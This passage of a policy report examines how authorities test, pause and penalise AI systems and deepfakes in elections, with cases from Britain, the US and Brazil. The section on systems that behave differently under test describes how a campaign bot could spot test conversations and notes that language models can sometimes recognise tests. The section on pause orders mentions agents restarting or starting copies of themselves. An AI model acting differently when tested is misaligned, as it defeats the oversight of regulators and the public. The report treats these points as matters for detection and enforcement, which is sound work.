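A short test can find common faults. If a bot got voting logistics wrong as often as the chatbots in the October test, 20 questions would probably expose it. Rare faults take many more tests to find. An authority that finds no breach in 149 tests can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 2 per cent, but in a system with 100,000 conversations there could still be almost 2,000 breaches. If there were 100, the authority would still find none in its 149 tests about six times out of seven.

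The arithmetic also assumes that the tests are independent. If testers ask the same question ten times with each of 15 profiles, and the bot gives each profile the same answer every time, the 150 conversations count as only 15. The chance of catching a 2 per cent fault then falls from 95 to 26 per cent. If scorers miss one breach in five, the authority needs 186 independent tests instead of 149 to keep the 95 per cent chance.

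Testers need fewer conversations if they know where to look. For example, a bot might make false statements only in Spanish. If a tenth of its conversations are in Spanish and a fifth of those contain a breach, the overall rate is again 2 per cent. Testing only in English would never find the fault, but 14 conversations in Spanish would have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Complaints can point testers to the right language or subject even when there are too few of them to prove anything.

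If each test conversation lasts nine minutes, as in the British persuasion experiments, and two people each spend three minutes scoring it, 149 conversations would take about 37 hours and 2,995 would take about 750. One person could read 2,995 logged conversations in about 150 hours, at three minutes each, and the logs show what real voters received. Audit tests are therefore best for detecting common faults, and log samples for measuring rare ones.

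Testing can reveal breaches without showing precisely how common they were. Three breaches in 149 tests would suggest a rate of 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 6 per cent. An authority that wants to fine a campaign according to the number of voters it misled would need the log.

### Systems that behave differently under test

An operator can defeat a fair test, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software recognised the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution only then. American researchers measured the exhaust on the road and found that the cars polluted more there than in the laboratory.

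To detect a test, a campaign bot's software could check whether a phone number belongs to somebody on the campaign's list, whether several numbers ask the same question in the same words, or whether a number belongs to a government office. A vendor could also set the bot to ignore anyone it had not texted first, for reasons unrelated to evading tests. Advanced language models can sometimes recognise a test without being programmed to, because the questions look artificial.

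Testers can make their tests harder to detect by recruiting registered voters who already receive the campaign's texts. These volunteers use their own phones, ask the questions in their own words and spread them over several days. This takes more organising than sending 149 texts from an office, and it needs volunteers from every group that the campaign targets.

The authority can use logs to check for evasion. Suppose 2 per cent of a random sample of real conversations contain breaches, but none of 300 tests do. If the tests had the same breach rate, that would happen by chance only about once in 400 times. The authority can also look for its own test conversations in the log. If an operator had deleted a random 2 per cent of the log, 149 tests would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the gap. This check would miss an operator who deleted only the conversations with breaches, unless one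 of the tests had produced a breach.

A finding about these systems can be out of date within months, because they can improve or get worse. Ahmed reports that when the Brennan Center repeated its image tests in October 2026, ChatGPT had stopped making realistic fakes of election fraud and drew cartoons instead. But Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. The States United Democracy Center found that between autumn 2025 and winter 2026 the rate of factual errors fell from 8.2 per cent to zero for ChatGPT and from 6.9 per cent to zero for Google's AI.

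If a campaign's bot fails one test and passes the next, the campaign may have honestly fixed the fault or tried to hide it. Officials can tell which if the log records who changed the bot's instructions, when, and the earlier wording. They also need to repeat the test without notice, perhaps a week later, in case the campaign has restored the old instructions. An operator with something to hide may prefer to keep no log, so the law has to treat a missing log as a breach in itself, with a penalty at least as large as the one the log might have led to.

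## Stopping breaches before polling day and penalising them

An authority with evidence of a breach has little time to stop it. A British general election campaign lasts 25 working days, from the dissolution of Parliament to the vote, but the Electoral Commission took almost 25 months to announce its findings on Vote Leave. American law requires much of the delay. Before the FEC can sue a campaign, it must allow 15 days for a reply to the complaint and another 15 for a reply to the staff's case. It must then try to negotiate a settlement for at least 15 days, even just before an election. A campaign that uses all this time can delay a lawsuit by more than six weeks.

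A penalty after the vote punishes the offender but seldom repairs the harm. Because ballots are secret, nobody can find out which voters a false message kept at home or won over. By the time the penalty is imposed, the winner has taken office and may have had nothing to do with the breach. Voters can vote again only if a court annuls the result.

Authorities and courts can choose from eight measures, listed here from mildest to most severe.

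| Measure | Who can order it | How fast | Proof needed | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to the affected candidate | Any authority | Hours | A reviewer's judgement that the material is probably fake | Small, though the candidate could use it to deny a genuine recording |
| Public correction | Any authority | Hours | Official facts, such as the polling date | The authority itself misleads voters |
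| Request to a platform | Any authority, but the platform decides | Hours to days | A probable breach of the law or the platform's rules | Lawful speech disappears, often without a hearing |
| Binding removal order | A court, or an authority with that power | Hours to days | A breach that looks clear at first sight | The state censors lawful speech in mid-campaign |
| Order to pause an AI system | Usually a court | Days | Saved conversations that show a breach likely to recur | A campaign loses contact with voters when it matters most |
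| Fine | An authority or a court | Months to years | Beyond reasonable doubt for the Electoral Commission, lower in some countries | A campaign loses money, which it can recover on appeal |
| Prosecution | Prosecutors, then a court | A year or more | Beyond reasonable doubt, usually including intent | An innocent person risks prison or disqualification |
| Annulment | A constitutional or election court | Days to a year | In Britain, an illegal practice by the winner or the winner's agent is enough | Valid votes count for nothing |

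Only the first five can normally take effect before polling day.

### Britain's deepfake pilot and the three-hour warning

From April to June 2026, the Electoral Commission tested a system for finding political deepfakes in England, Scotland and Wales, which all voted on 7 May. The Commission built it with an innovation unit in the Home Office. The software scanned online posts for fake audio and video that depicted candidates or misled voters about the election process. It gave suspicious items a confidence score, and a human analyst reviewed each one before the Commission acted.

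*UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports the results that the Commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, gave at a party conference in October. The software analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Analysts judged ten of these seriously misleading, and the Commission referred them to social media companies or the police. Rangarajan said none had much effect.

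About 93 per cent of the flags therefore led to no referral. Some of these 137 items may have been AI-made but harmless, such as obvious satire, so the figure isn't an error rate. The workload was light, at fewer than two items a day.

Rangarajan did not say how many misleading fakes the software missed, which is the more important figure. Checking a random sample of the unflagged posts would hardly help, because if the software had missed ten serious fakes, a sample of 3,000 posts would have only about a 1 per cent chance of containing one. The Commission could learn more by planting a few hundred fakes of its own in the test data and counting how many the software caught.

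By contrast, in a poll about the same elections by the think tank Demos, 30 per cent of more than 2,000 voters said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated item about a candidate or politician (Lepper, 2026, *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates*). That category is much wider than the Commission's ten, since it includes openly AI-made images, and voters can mistake real footage for fake. But the pilot may also have missed a good deal. Rangarajan told MPs in January that the Commission could not see into closed WhatsApp and Facebook groups, and scanning posts cannot reveal what a campaign bot writes to one voter.

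The Commission now plans to warn candidates and parties within three hours of a significant deepfake appearing, which Rangarajan thinks is about how long one takes to go viral. It will not try to identify the maker first, because that can take weeks or months.

Rangarajan is guarding against a repeat of what happened in Ireland in October 2025, when a fake news broadcast showed the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records him telling MPs that the video received several hundred thousand views in the three days it was online. Connolly still won. If the views had arrived evenly, removing the video after three hours would have prevented about 96 per cent of them. The reduction would have been smaller if most people watched early, and a warning alone would not have taken the video down.

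A warning gives the candidate time to deny the fake. Rangarajan said the Commission would also publicly contradict false claims about the election itself, such as that a candidate has withdrawn or the polling date has changed, since it knows the facts. It will not judge what candidates say about each other. Publicity can spread a fake further, so the Commission may keep quiet about one that few people have seen. Eichler (2026) notes in *Fighting the Fakes* that calling a genuine recording a deepfake would itself be misinformation.

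Mistakes by a campaign's texting bot are easier to correct than mistakes in a viral video. If the bot gives voters the wrong polling day, the vendor's log lists every number that received it. The authority can ask the campaign to text the right date to those people the same afternoon, without repeating the wrong one to anyone else.

### Removing material by request or by order

The Commission can ask a platform to remove material but cannot force it to. Before the 2024 general election it asked several companies to take down misleading content, including one company that had announced that the election was over and named the winner. When Eichler asked what would happen if a platform refused, Rangarajan replied that the Commission's role was to alert the right organisations, preserve the evidence and inform the public. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), summarising a Guardian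 report, wrote that the Commission was seeking legally enforceable takedown powers.

Much fake political content breaks no British law. One MP told the committee about 73 TikTok accounts that used real news footage and AI-generated voices to show Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announcing policies his government did not have. The accounts had posted more than 6,000 videos since the previous May. When asked who was responsible for dealing with them, Rangarajan said he did not think anyone was.

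The same gap protected the maker of a video in which the Conservative MP George Freeman appeared to defect to Reform UK. The Metropolitan Police decided that the video did not meet the test for a crime. Rangarajan thought a prosecution would have been more likely in an election period, when the offence of making false statements about a candidate applies. Even then, the outcome would be uncertain. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, points out that the offence dates from the era of printed leaflets and does not mention synthetic audio or video.

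British law has one quick remedy that suits deepfakes well. Under the same 1983 act, a candidate can ask a court for a temporary injunction against anyone who repeats a false statement about their character or conduct, and needs only to show that the statement appears to be false. But an injunction works only against someone the court can reach, and deepfake makers are often anonymous. The act also makes it an offence to knowingly publish a false claim that a candidate has withdrawn, if the purpose is to help another candidate. A British version of the Connolly video could break that rule.

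Ministers have refused to go further and ban deepfakes of politicians. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that when several peers called for a ban in a House of Lords debate on 30 November 2026, the government replied that there was no reliable way to tell what is AI-made. That is a good reason not to punish people based on a detector's result alone, but a weaker reason to reject a ban, since candidates know whether they made a speech and can often prove where they were. Officials would still need evidence beyond a candidate's denial, because a candidate may lie about an embarrassing recording.

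Since January 2024, South Korea has banned the use of realistic AI-made images, audio or video for election campaigning in the 90 days before a vote, even with a label. Offenders risk up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (about £5,000 to £27,000). The National Election Commission can require websites to remove such material without delay, and the website or the person who posted it can object within three days.

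The commission counted 388 violations around the April 2024 parliamentary election and about 10,500 around the June 2025 presidential election. In most cases it had the material removed. The 27-fold rise could mean that deepfakes became much more common, that officials searched harder, or both. The figures also can't be compared with the British pilot's ten referrals, because the Korean ban covers flattering and harmless clips as well as misleading ones. A broad ban spares officials from judging whether a video deceives anyone, but it also means they remove thousands of items that may have hurt nobody.

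India relies on short deadlines. In May 2024 its election commission told parties to take down deepfakes on their own accounts within three hours of learning about them, and it repeated the deadline in October 2025 along with a labelling rule. In February 2026 the national government also cut platforms' deadline for obeying court or government removal orders from 36 hours to three.

A platform can delete a video within three hours, but its lawyers can hardly assess in that time whether the order is lawful. If the platform risks losing its legal protection, it will usually delete the video before they finish. This is particularly dangerous when the government issuing the orders is also contesting the election. An independent court or electoral authority can use the same deadline more safely, as long as someone reviews each order within a day or so and the platform restores anything it removed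 by mistake.

Even a reliable removal procedure can be too slow. Edward Morello, an MP who had visited Romania's electoral authority, told the committee that officials there waited for a report, filled in a two-page form, got internal approval and then notified the platform. This took 24 hours. Thousands of reports arrived on some days, and the same material often reappeared under another name.

### What an order to pause an AI agent must name

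Removing one message does little if the AI agent that wrote it can write another. A pause order would stop the agent while officials investigate. Few campaign laws mention such an order, so most authorities would have to ask a court for an injunction.

Courts want injunctions to be precise. In the civil case over the New Hampshire robocalls, the voters' lawyers asked for an order forbidding Steve Kramer to violate several named statutes. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) rejected that wording as too vague, because anyone who can be punished for disobeying an order must be able to tell what it prohibits. It recommended prohibiting specific acts instead, such as making automated election calls with a convincingly altered recording of someone who has not consented.

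An order that tells a campaign to "stop misleading voters" would have the same weakness. An AI agent may also keep working after its operator has done what the order literally requires. If an agent texts voters in several languages and gives Spanish speakers the wrong polling day, an effective order would have to cover four things.

The operator is whoever can stop the agent. An order to stop the agent should name both the campaign and its vendor, because the campaign may have no access to the controls and the vendor may otherwise wait for the campaign's instructions.

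An order to stop a breach should cover every account the AI agent controls, including phone numbers, social media profiles, advertising accounts and any payment card it can use. Because an agent that can open accounts may have some that officials have not found, the order should give the operator a few hours to list them all. Phone carriers and platforms can then block the accounts if the operator does nothing.

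An operator's software usually needs a key, a kind of password, to use a provider's model. The provider can cancel the key within minutes, even if the operator ignores the order. If the operator runs a downloaded model, the order should instead name the server and the company that hosts it. Messages already waiting to go out can be sent without the model, so the texting service has to hold them.

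An order to stop an agent should cover any system that uses the same instructions or contact list, because copies are easy to overlook. The operator may run the agent on several machines, schedule it to restart automatically or have a backup with the same instructions. The agent may also have started other agents to do parts of its work. The order should also forbid the operator from restarting the agent under another name.

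The order also needs an end date and a way for the operator to have it lifted sooner, such as by passing a new audit test. It should require the operator to preserve the logs, since a hasty shutdown could destroy evidence. Human staff should still be able to text voters, and the system should keep processing requests to stop receiving messages.

How much of a bot to pause depends on how common the fault is. The Wisconsin bot had about 10,000 exchanges in less than three weeks, or roughly 500 a day. A two-day pause would prevent about 1,000 conversations and so lose such a campaign about 30 votes, using the earlier estimate of three changed votes per hundred. If 2 per cent of conversations gave the wrong polling day, leaving the bot running for those two days would misinform about 20 people. A complete pause could then lose the campaign more votes than it saved, while an order to stop only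 the answers about voting dates would lose it almost none. If the error rate were 14 per cent, 140 people would be at risk and a complete pause would be easy to defend.

### The New Hampshire robocall and the unpaid penalties

The calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice went out on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's primary. Kramer had paid a magician $150 for the recording, according to Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. The calls reached nearly 10,000 phones. The next day, the state's attorney general publicly told voters to ignore the message. This was the mildest official response in the case and the only one before the vote.

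Investigators traced the calls to a Texas company within about two weeks, but the penalties took far longer. The FCC (2024), the telecoms regulator, proposed fining Kramer $6 million in May, and its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) imposed the fine in September, eight months after the calls. The FCC fined him for transmitting false caller identification, so it did not need a law on deepfakes.

The criminal case went to trial in June 2025. Kramer faced 11 charges of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 of impersonating a candidate. He argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was only a straw poll that the national Democratic Party had not approved. His lawyers added that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate there. The jury acquitted him on every count.

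The League of Women Voters, a civic group, and three voters sued Kramer separately. His acquittal did not block the lawsuit, because a civil claim only has to be more likely true than not. He never responded, and the judge ruled against him by default in November 2025. Each voter was due $500 under federal telephone law and $2,000 under state law, and the judge tripled the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted deliberately. All three had recognised the call as fake and voted anyway, but the laws penalised the call itself, so they did not have to prove that it had worked.

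Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December that Kramer had said he would pay neither the $22,500 nor the $6 million. There is no sign that he has paid since.

A Supreme Court ruling has made refusing to pay an FCC fine less risky. In June 2026 the court held by eight votes to one that the regulator's fines are not binding by themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that someone who refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and wins before a jury. No interest builds up in the meantime. The department has five years from the order to sue, which in Kramer's case means until September 2029. It does not appear to have sued him yet. It has pursued similar cases, winning a judgment of nearly $10 million in Montana against a man named Rhodes, who had also made thousands of calls with false caller identification.

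By contrast, Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed in August 2024 to pay the FCC $1 million, and it and two other firms settled with the League, according to Free Speech For People's *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*. A phone company depends on its regulator to stay in business, so it is less able than a consultant to ignore the regulator's letters. Authorities that want to make a penalty effective or stop a bot will often get further with the carrier, vendor or provider than with the person who gave the instructions.

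The rules behind the case may also weaken. In October 2026 the FCC asked for comments on a request by the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political organisations make AI-voice calls to mobile phones without consent (JC Post's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026)). False caller identification and voter intimidation would remain illegal.

### Annulling the result

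Courts seldom annul elections, and a rerun doesn't restore the original contest. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled an election within 12 days, but critics found the evidence too thin. British courts demand more proof and take longer. In May 2010 the Labour MP Phil Woolas held his seat in Oldham by 103 votes after publishing leaflets that falsely linked his Liberal Democrat rival, Elwyn Watkins, to Muslim extremists. An election court annulled the result six months later and barred Woolas from standing for three years. Labour comfortably beat Watkins in the rerun the following January.

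A similar ruling on a campaign bot would depend on who had run it. If a supporter unconnected to the campaign had sent the messages, the British rule would normally leave the winner in place, however many voters the messages had misled. Most AI breaches by outsiders would therefore be punishable only through fines and prosecution.

### What a fine has to cost

A fine deters a calculating offender only if the amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from the breach. The British government's proposed increase in the maximum fine would change this calculation considerably.

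| Chance of paying the maximum | £20,000 maximum | £500,000 maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | £1,000 | £25,000 |
| 20% | £4,000 | £100,000 |
| 50% | £10,000 | £250,000 |

If an offender has a 20 per cent chance of being fined, the present maximum of £20,000 costs them £4,000 on average. At 5p a call, the price used earlier for a campaign with its own software, £4,000 would buy 80,000 calls, about one for every voter in a typical constituency. A party could reasonably treat such a fine as a small extra cost of campaigning. The higher maximum would raise the average cost to £100,000, several times what a parliamentary candidate may legally spend in the final weeks.

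The gain from a breach is harder to estimate. An MP earns more than £90,000 a year, or about £450,000 over a five-year term. If an illegal AI campaign raised a candidate's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, the expected gain in salary alone would be about £22,500. That is more than five times the expected cost of a breach today, but less than a quarter of the expected cost under the higher maximum fine. A candidate also risks losing the seat and being barred from standing, which would deter many people more than either fine.

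National campaigns have much more to gain. Vote Leave exceeded its limit by almost £500,000 and presumably thought the advertising was worth at least that much. With a 20 per cent chance of being caught, only a fine of about £2.5 million would have cancelled out the gain. The Commission can fine each offence separately, but even four fines at the new maximum would bring the expected cost to £400,000, slightly less than the gain.

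Raising the chance of being caught from 20 to 50 per cent raises the expected fine as much as multiplying the fine itself by two and a half, and it hurts honest campaigns less when they make a mistake. Logs, audit tests and activity reports all raise that chance. But detection doesn't help if the offender doesn't pay. Kramer's $6 million fine, far larger than even the proposed British maximum, appears to have cost him nothing so far.

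## Brazil's AI rules in the 2026 election

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) can make rules, order content removed and decide cases without going through another body, and in 2026 it used all three powers on AI. The main candidates for president were the incumbent, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, a son of the former president Jair Bolsonaro. Brazilians voted in the first round on 4 October.

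### A court that makes its own rules

Brazil created its electoral courts in 1932 to take control of elections away from local political bosses. The courts keep the voter register, run the voting machines, approve candidacies and judge disputes. The highest of them, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), has seven judges: three from the Supreme Court, two from the Superior Court of Justice, and two lawyers whom the president picks from lists drawn up by the Supreme Court.

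The court's power to write rules comes from Congress. The 1997 elections law requires it to issue its instructions by 5 March of an election year, after a public hearing. Since 2017 the law has also required it to adapt the rules on online campaigning to the technology in use at each election. Under the constitution, a law that changes the electoral process does not apply to a vote held within the following year, so the court can respond to a new technology closer to an election than Congress can. But the 1997 law forbids the court to restrict rights or create new penalties.

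The court put Kassio Nunes Marques, then its vice-president, in charge of revising the rules for 2026. He held a hearing on 4 February and reported 326 suggestions on campaign publicity. The judges unanimously adopted TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) on 2 March, three days before the deadline. It amends Resolution 23.610 of 2019, the court's general rules on campaign publicity.

The electoral court changed its draft rules in response to the consultation, according to *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026), a technical note by Article 19 and two other Brazilian digital-rights groups. Speakers at the hearings opposed a clause that would have let individuals pay to promote criticism of the government before the official campaign, and the court dropped it. The court also accepted a proposal from several of these groups to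 regulate chatbots.

### What Resolution 23.755 requires

In 2024, the court added AI rules to the 2019 resolution. Campaigns had to label AI-made material and could not use deepfakes. They could run chatbots only if the bots identified themselves and did not pretend to be the candidate or another real person. Resolution 23.755 later tightened these rules and added duties for the companies that supply the technology.

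| Rule | Who must obey | Operative words, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Whoever is responsible for the campaign material | An "explicit, prominent and accessible" notice that the content was made or manipulated, and with what technology |
| Declaration field | Platforms that sell political advertising | A "specific field" in which the advertiser declares any use of AI |
| Blackout near the vote | Everyone, including people who post for free | No "new synthetic content" using the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, "even if labelled" |
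| Ban on recommendations | Companies that offer AI systems | They may not "rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise" candidates or parties, "even if requested by the user" |

The labeling rule is broader than most American state laws because it applies whether or not the material deceives anyone. It exempts routine retouching, logos and common montages that show candidates beside their allies.

The blackout runs from 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after it. If the 72 hours count back from the close of voting, it began at 5 pm Brasília time on Thursday 1 October. The rule covers only new material, so a labelled clip from the week before could stay online. Nunes Marques told the other judges that the aim was to prevent unwelcome surprises at the most critical moment. But the rule also blocks harmless material, such as a candidate's speech newly dubbed by AI into an Indigenous language.

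The ban on recommendations also forbids AI companies from giving opinions, stating a preference between candidates or favouring anyone "directly or indirectly". It probably bars providers in Brazil from offering what the voter in West Virginia asked of ChatGPT, which was to weigh candidates against his own principles. Read literally, the ban would also cover a vendor that runs a campaign's own persuasion system, since such a system is meant to recommend a candidate. The 2024 rule permits those systems if they are labelled, so judges will probably apply the new ban only to general-purpose chatbots.

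Brazilian rules forbid campaigns from sending bulk messages to people who have not agreed to receive them. A campaign that copied the Wisconsin operation by texting 1.1 million undecided voters without their consent would therefore break the rules with its initial texts, regardless of what the bot wrote in reply. The publicity rules do not cover messages that individuals send each other privately or in closed groups with the recipients' consent. This protects private conversation, but it also lets a supporter circulate an AI-made clip in a family WhatsApp group without a label.

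The court cannot create new penalties, so the resolution relies on existing ones. Platforms must immediately remove material that breaks the label rule or the blackout, either on their own initiative or on a judge's order. The court may also treat a breach as an abuse of power, for which a candidate can be barred from standing or removed from office. The general fine for unlawful online campaigning is 5,000 to 30,000 reais, very roughly $1,000 to $6,000. The elections law also lets the court suspend access to offending content for up to 24 hours and double the period each time the offence is repeated.

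A platform that fails to act immediately on unlabelled AI material shares liability with the person who posted it. It also shares liability if it knows the court has ordered something removed and fails to act immediately on copies, even without a second order. Romanian officials had complained that deleted material kept returning under other names, and the rule on copies addresses that problem.

Two further provisions help with evidence. A judge who finds it too hard for the complainant to prove manipulation can reverse the burden of proof, but must give reasons. The person who published the material then has to show how and at which stages they used AI, and that the information is true. Reversing the burden suits AI-generated material because detectors identify it poorly and the person who made a video usually has the original files. Electoral courts may also sign agreements with universities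 for forensic help.

The ban on recommendations is the weakest of the rules on penalties because its text sets no fine. To enforce it, the court depends mostly on a separate instrument, the compliance plan.

### Compliance plans under Ordinance 463

In Ordinance 463, signed on 27 July, the TSE (2026) set out who must file a compliance plan and what it must contain. In the plan, a platform or provider tells the authority how it will meet the election rules.

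The duty covers services that distribute users' political content, messaging services with public channels or open groups, and services that let users generate synthetic content with AI. It applies to companies with more than five million monthly users in Brazil, about 3 per cent of the electorate, counted across all services in the same group. Google's Gemini and Meta AI are therefore covered because of their owners' other products, while a company that offers only a chatbot needs more than five million users for that chatbot alone. The court can demand a simplified plan from a smaller company whose service matters to the election. Email, closed video meetings, non-profit encyclopedias and sites for sharing open-source software are exempt. Smaller and exempt companies must still obey the underlying rules.

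Most vendors of campaign bots would be far too small to file a plan, and a plan cannot cover a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own.

Each measure in a plan needs a deadline, an expected result and a way of checking progress. General promises do not count, and neither does a company's unsupported word that it complies. For AI systems, the company has to describe:

- the safeguards that stop the system from favouring a candidate or party;
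- the safeguards against sexual images of candidates and against advertising that amounts to political violence against women;
- how it detects and blocks attempts to get round these safeguards;
- how it labels synthetic content in ordinary posts;
- its schedule of stress tests, before and during the election period.

Platforms also have to explain how they would detect networks of fake accounts without flagging genuine supporters who coordinate openly. Failing to detect a particular network is not in itself a breach. They need an automatic switch for the blackout that works across time zones, with a manual fallback. They must also show how they check an advertiser's declaration about AI and attach it to the public record of the advertisement.

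Companies divide the plan into a public part and a restricted part that only designated court staff may read. The public part must at least list each measure, explain what it does and give one overall indicator of its results. A company may withhold some information even from the court by citing trade secrets, foreign law or technical impossibility. If the court's president rejects the reason, the court publicly records that the company partially failed to comply.

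The court's president, Nunes Marques as of July, reviews the plans and can ask questions, order corrections or have the court carry out a technical audit. Companies get at least ten working days to answer questions or make corrections.

A company that files its plan by the 16 August deadline keeps provisional permission to sell political advertising, whatever the plan's quality. If the court's president later finds the plan inadequate, he can put the company under direct supervision, in which the court itself demands the information, category by category. If he finally declares the plan unfit, the company loses its permission. A company that misses the deadline loses its permission until the court approves its plan, and the court's website lists it as a defaulter until it files.

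The ordinance appeared on 30 July and gave companies 17 days to write a plan, which left seven weeks before the first round. A single demand for information under direct supervision could take three weeks, since a company may take ten working days to respond and ask for five more. Approving a plan before the vote was possible, but correcting a bad one and checking the correction would have been difficult.

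The main sanction, losing the right to sell political advertising, hurts Meta but also has no effect on some of the companies that matter most for AI. These include chatbot companies that sell no political advertising and Google, which stopped carrying it in Brazil in 2024. The ordinance partly covers such exits. If the court finds paid campaign content on a platform that claims to ban it, the platform takes on a seller's duties unless it has documented real precautions in its plan. The platform must also answer the court's requests for data on every advertisement it carried during the election. By contrast, when Google left the EU political advertising market, researchers lost part of the historical record.

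The remaining checks on chatbots are bad publicity, direct supervision, and lawsuits by candidates, parties or prosecutors. A company can still face all three after its plan is approved.

### Do the chatbots obey?

The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) created a public test based on the ban on recommendations. The test is called *Boca de IA*, a play on *boca de urna*, the Brazilian term for canvassing at the polls, which is illegal on election day. It covers ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Claude. Testers ask these systems questions a voter might ask, including "who should I vote for?", about the presidency and the governorships of São Paulo, Bahia, Rio Grande do Sul, Goiás and Pará. They repeat the test in rounds through the pre-campaign and campaign periods, adding states and races for Congress.

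Each round tests whether the chatbot ranks candidates, how good its sources are and whether it invents facts. Only the ranking test corresponds directly to the ban. A chatbot could comply by refusing to recommend anyone and still give voters false information about the candidates.

By the eve of the first round, chatbots were generally avoiding outright recommendations. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, reported a study by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and research institute. The study found that the systems differed in how they presented the options, but when an answer named both Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro, Lula came first 98.7 per cent of the time. The report cautions that this order is not a sign of political preference.

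Lula may have been listed first for innocent reasons. He is the sitting president, and his party's ballot number, 13, comes before the Liberal Party's 22. Alphabetical order by first name does not explain it, because that would have put Flávio first. Studies of American ballots have found that the first name listed can gain a small advantage, mainly in contests where voters know little about the candidates, so the effect on this race was probably tiny. Still, the resolution forbids companies to "prioritise" a candidate even indirectly, and a fixed order that nearly always favours the same person arguably does that. Providers could remove the problem by randomising the order, which is easy to do and to check.

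Other implied recommendations are much harder to remove. If a voter asks which candidates want to lower taxes, a truthful answer may name only one. A chatbot that lists only five of the presidential candidates favours those five, and one that refuses to discuss candidates at all benefits those voters already know. No useful answer about candidates is neutral in every respect, so a literal reading of the ban would forbid nearly all such answers. A workable standard would allow factual answers to specific questions if the chatbot treats comparable candidates alike, but forbid it from concluding which candidate the voter should choose.

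Boselli and colleagues welcomed the ban. They cite a survey in which 9.7 per cent of Brazilians, and 13.3 per cent of those aged 25 to 34, used AI chatbots as a source of information in 2025. They worry that people receive wrong answers privately, where nobody else can notice errors or unequal treatment. This is a good argument for accuracy and even-handedness, but a weaker one against advice that a voter has asked for, since Gemini's advice would have served most people in the German experiment. The Brazilian court decided that avoiding bias towards some parties mattered more than keeping that help.

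### The avatar of Jair Bolsonaro

The hardest case arose before the campaign officially began, when an AI-generated avatar of Jair Bolsonaro addressed delegates at the Liberal Party's national convention on 25 July. Bolsonaro was serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt, under house arrest on humanitarian grounds. According to The Brazilian Report's *An AI Bolsonaro tests Brazil's election courts*, he was legally barred from speaking at all. The avatar complained of being "imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision" and asked the delegates to welcome Flávio "with open arms".

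This looked like a clear breach of the rules as written. The court had banned, throughout the campaign, deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even with the consent of the person shown (Correio Braziliense, 2026). Its definition covered any synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person. The federation formed by Lula's Workers' Party and two allied parties asked the court to act.

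The Supreme Court and the electoral court then disagreed over which should handle the case. Correio Braziliense's *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (2026) described opposing views between Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court justice who oversees Bolsonaro's sentence, and Nunes Marques. Three electoral judges thought Moraes was interfering, because the video concerned the October contest and was therefore a matter for their court, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Ministros do TSE veem interferência de Moraes em cobrança sobre IA* (2026). Both courts had a plausible claim, since the video raised questions about both Bolsonaro's sentence (whether he had evaded a ban on speaking) and the campaign (whether a party had used a deepfake).

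Observers expected the electoral court to rule against the avatar. Brígido (2026), in *TSE deve julgar na próxima semana se proíbe avatares feitos com IA*, added that some judges found the ban hard to apply because the term "deepfake" had no definition. It did have one, but it was broad enough to include a cartoon. Before the 2026 revision, the election-law specialists Coura, Liz and Gomes had argued in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that the rules treated similar situations inconsistently, since generative AI could now produce from nothing what had once required altering a real video. The same clip might be lawful with a label if a judge considered it synthetic content, but banned outright if the judge considered it a deepfake.

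On 1 September, 38 days after the convention and 33 days before the vote, the court voted four to three to reject the Workers' Party federation's request for urgent action. According to AP (2026), the court reasoned that the video was meant for a private party event before the candidacy became official and was not a political advertisement for public airing.

The judges also set a general test with three parts, according to Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026). The ban applies only if the material is realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording, its purpose is to create, reproduce or alter a person's image, voice or statements, and it counts as campaign publicity. AP reports a five-to-two vote on the definition, while Meio News attaches that vote to the campaign publicity requirement. The Meio News version is probably more exact, since it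 names the two dissenters on that point.

Nunes Marques, André Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira formed the majority. The judges did not simply side with whoever had appointed them. Jair Bolsonaro had appointed Nunes Marques and Mendonça to the Supreme Court, which was bound to raise suspicion, but Lula had appointed Toffoli.

The realism requirement is a sensible fix. It limits the outright ban to material that could fool somebody and leaves cartoons and obvious satire to the label rule. It also means officials must again judge how real something looks, which the broader wording did not require.

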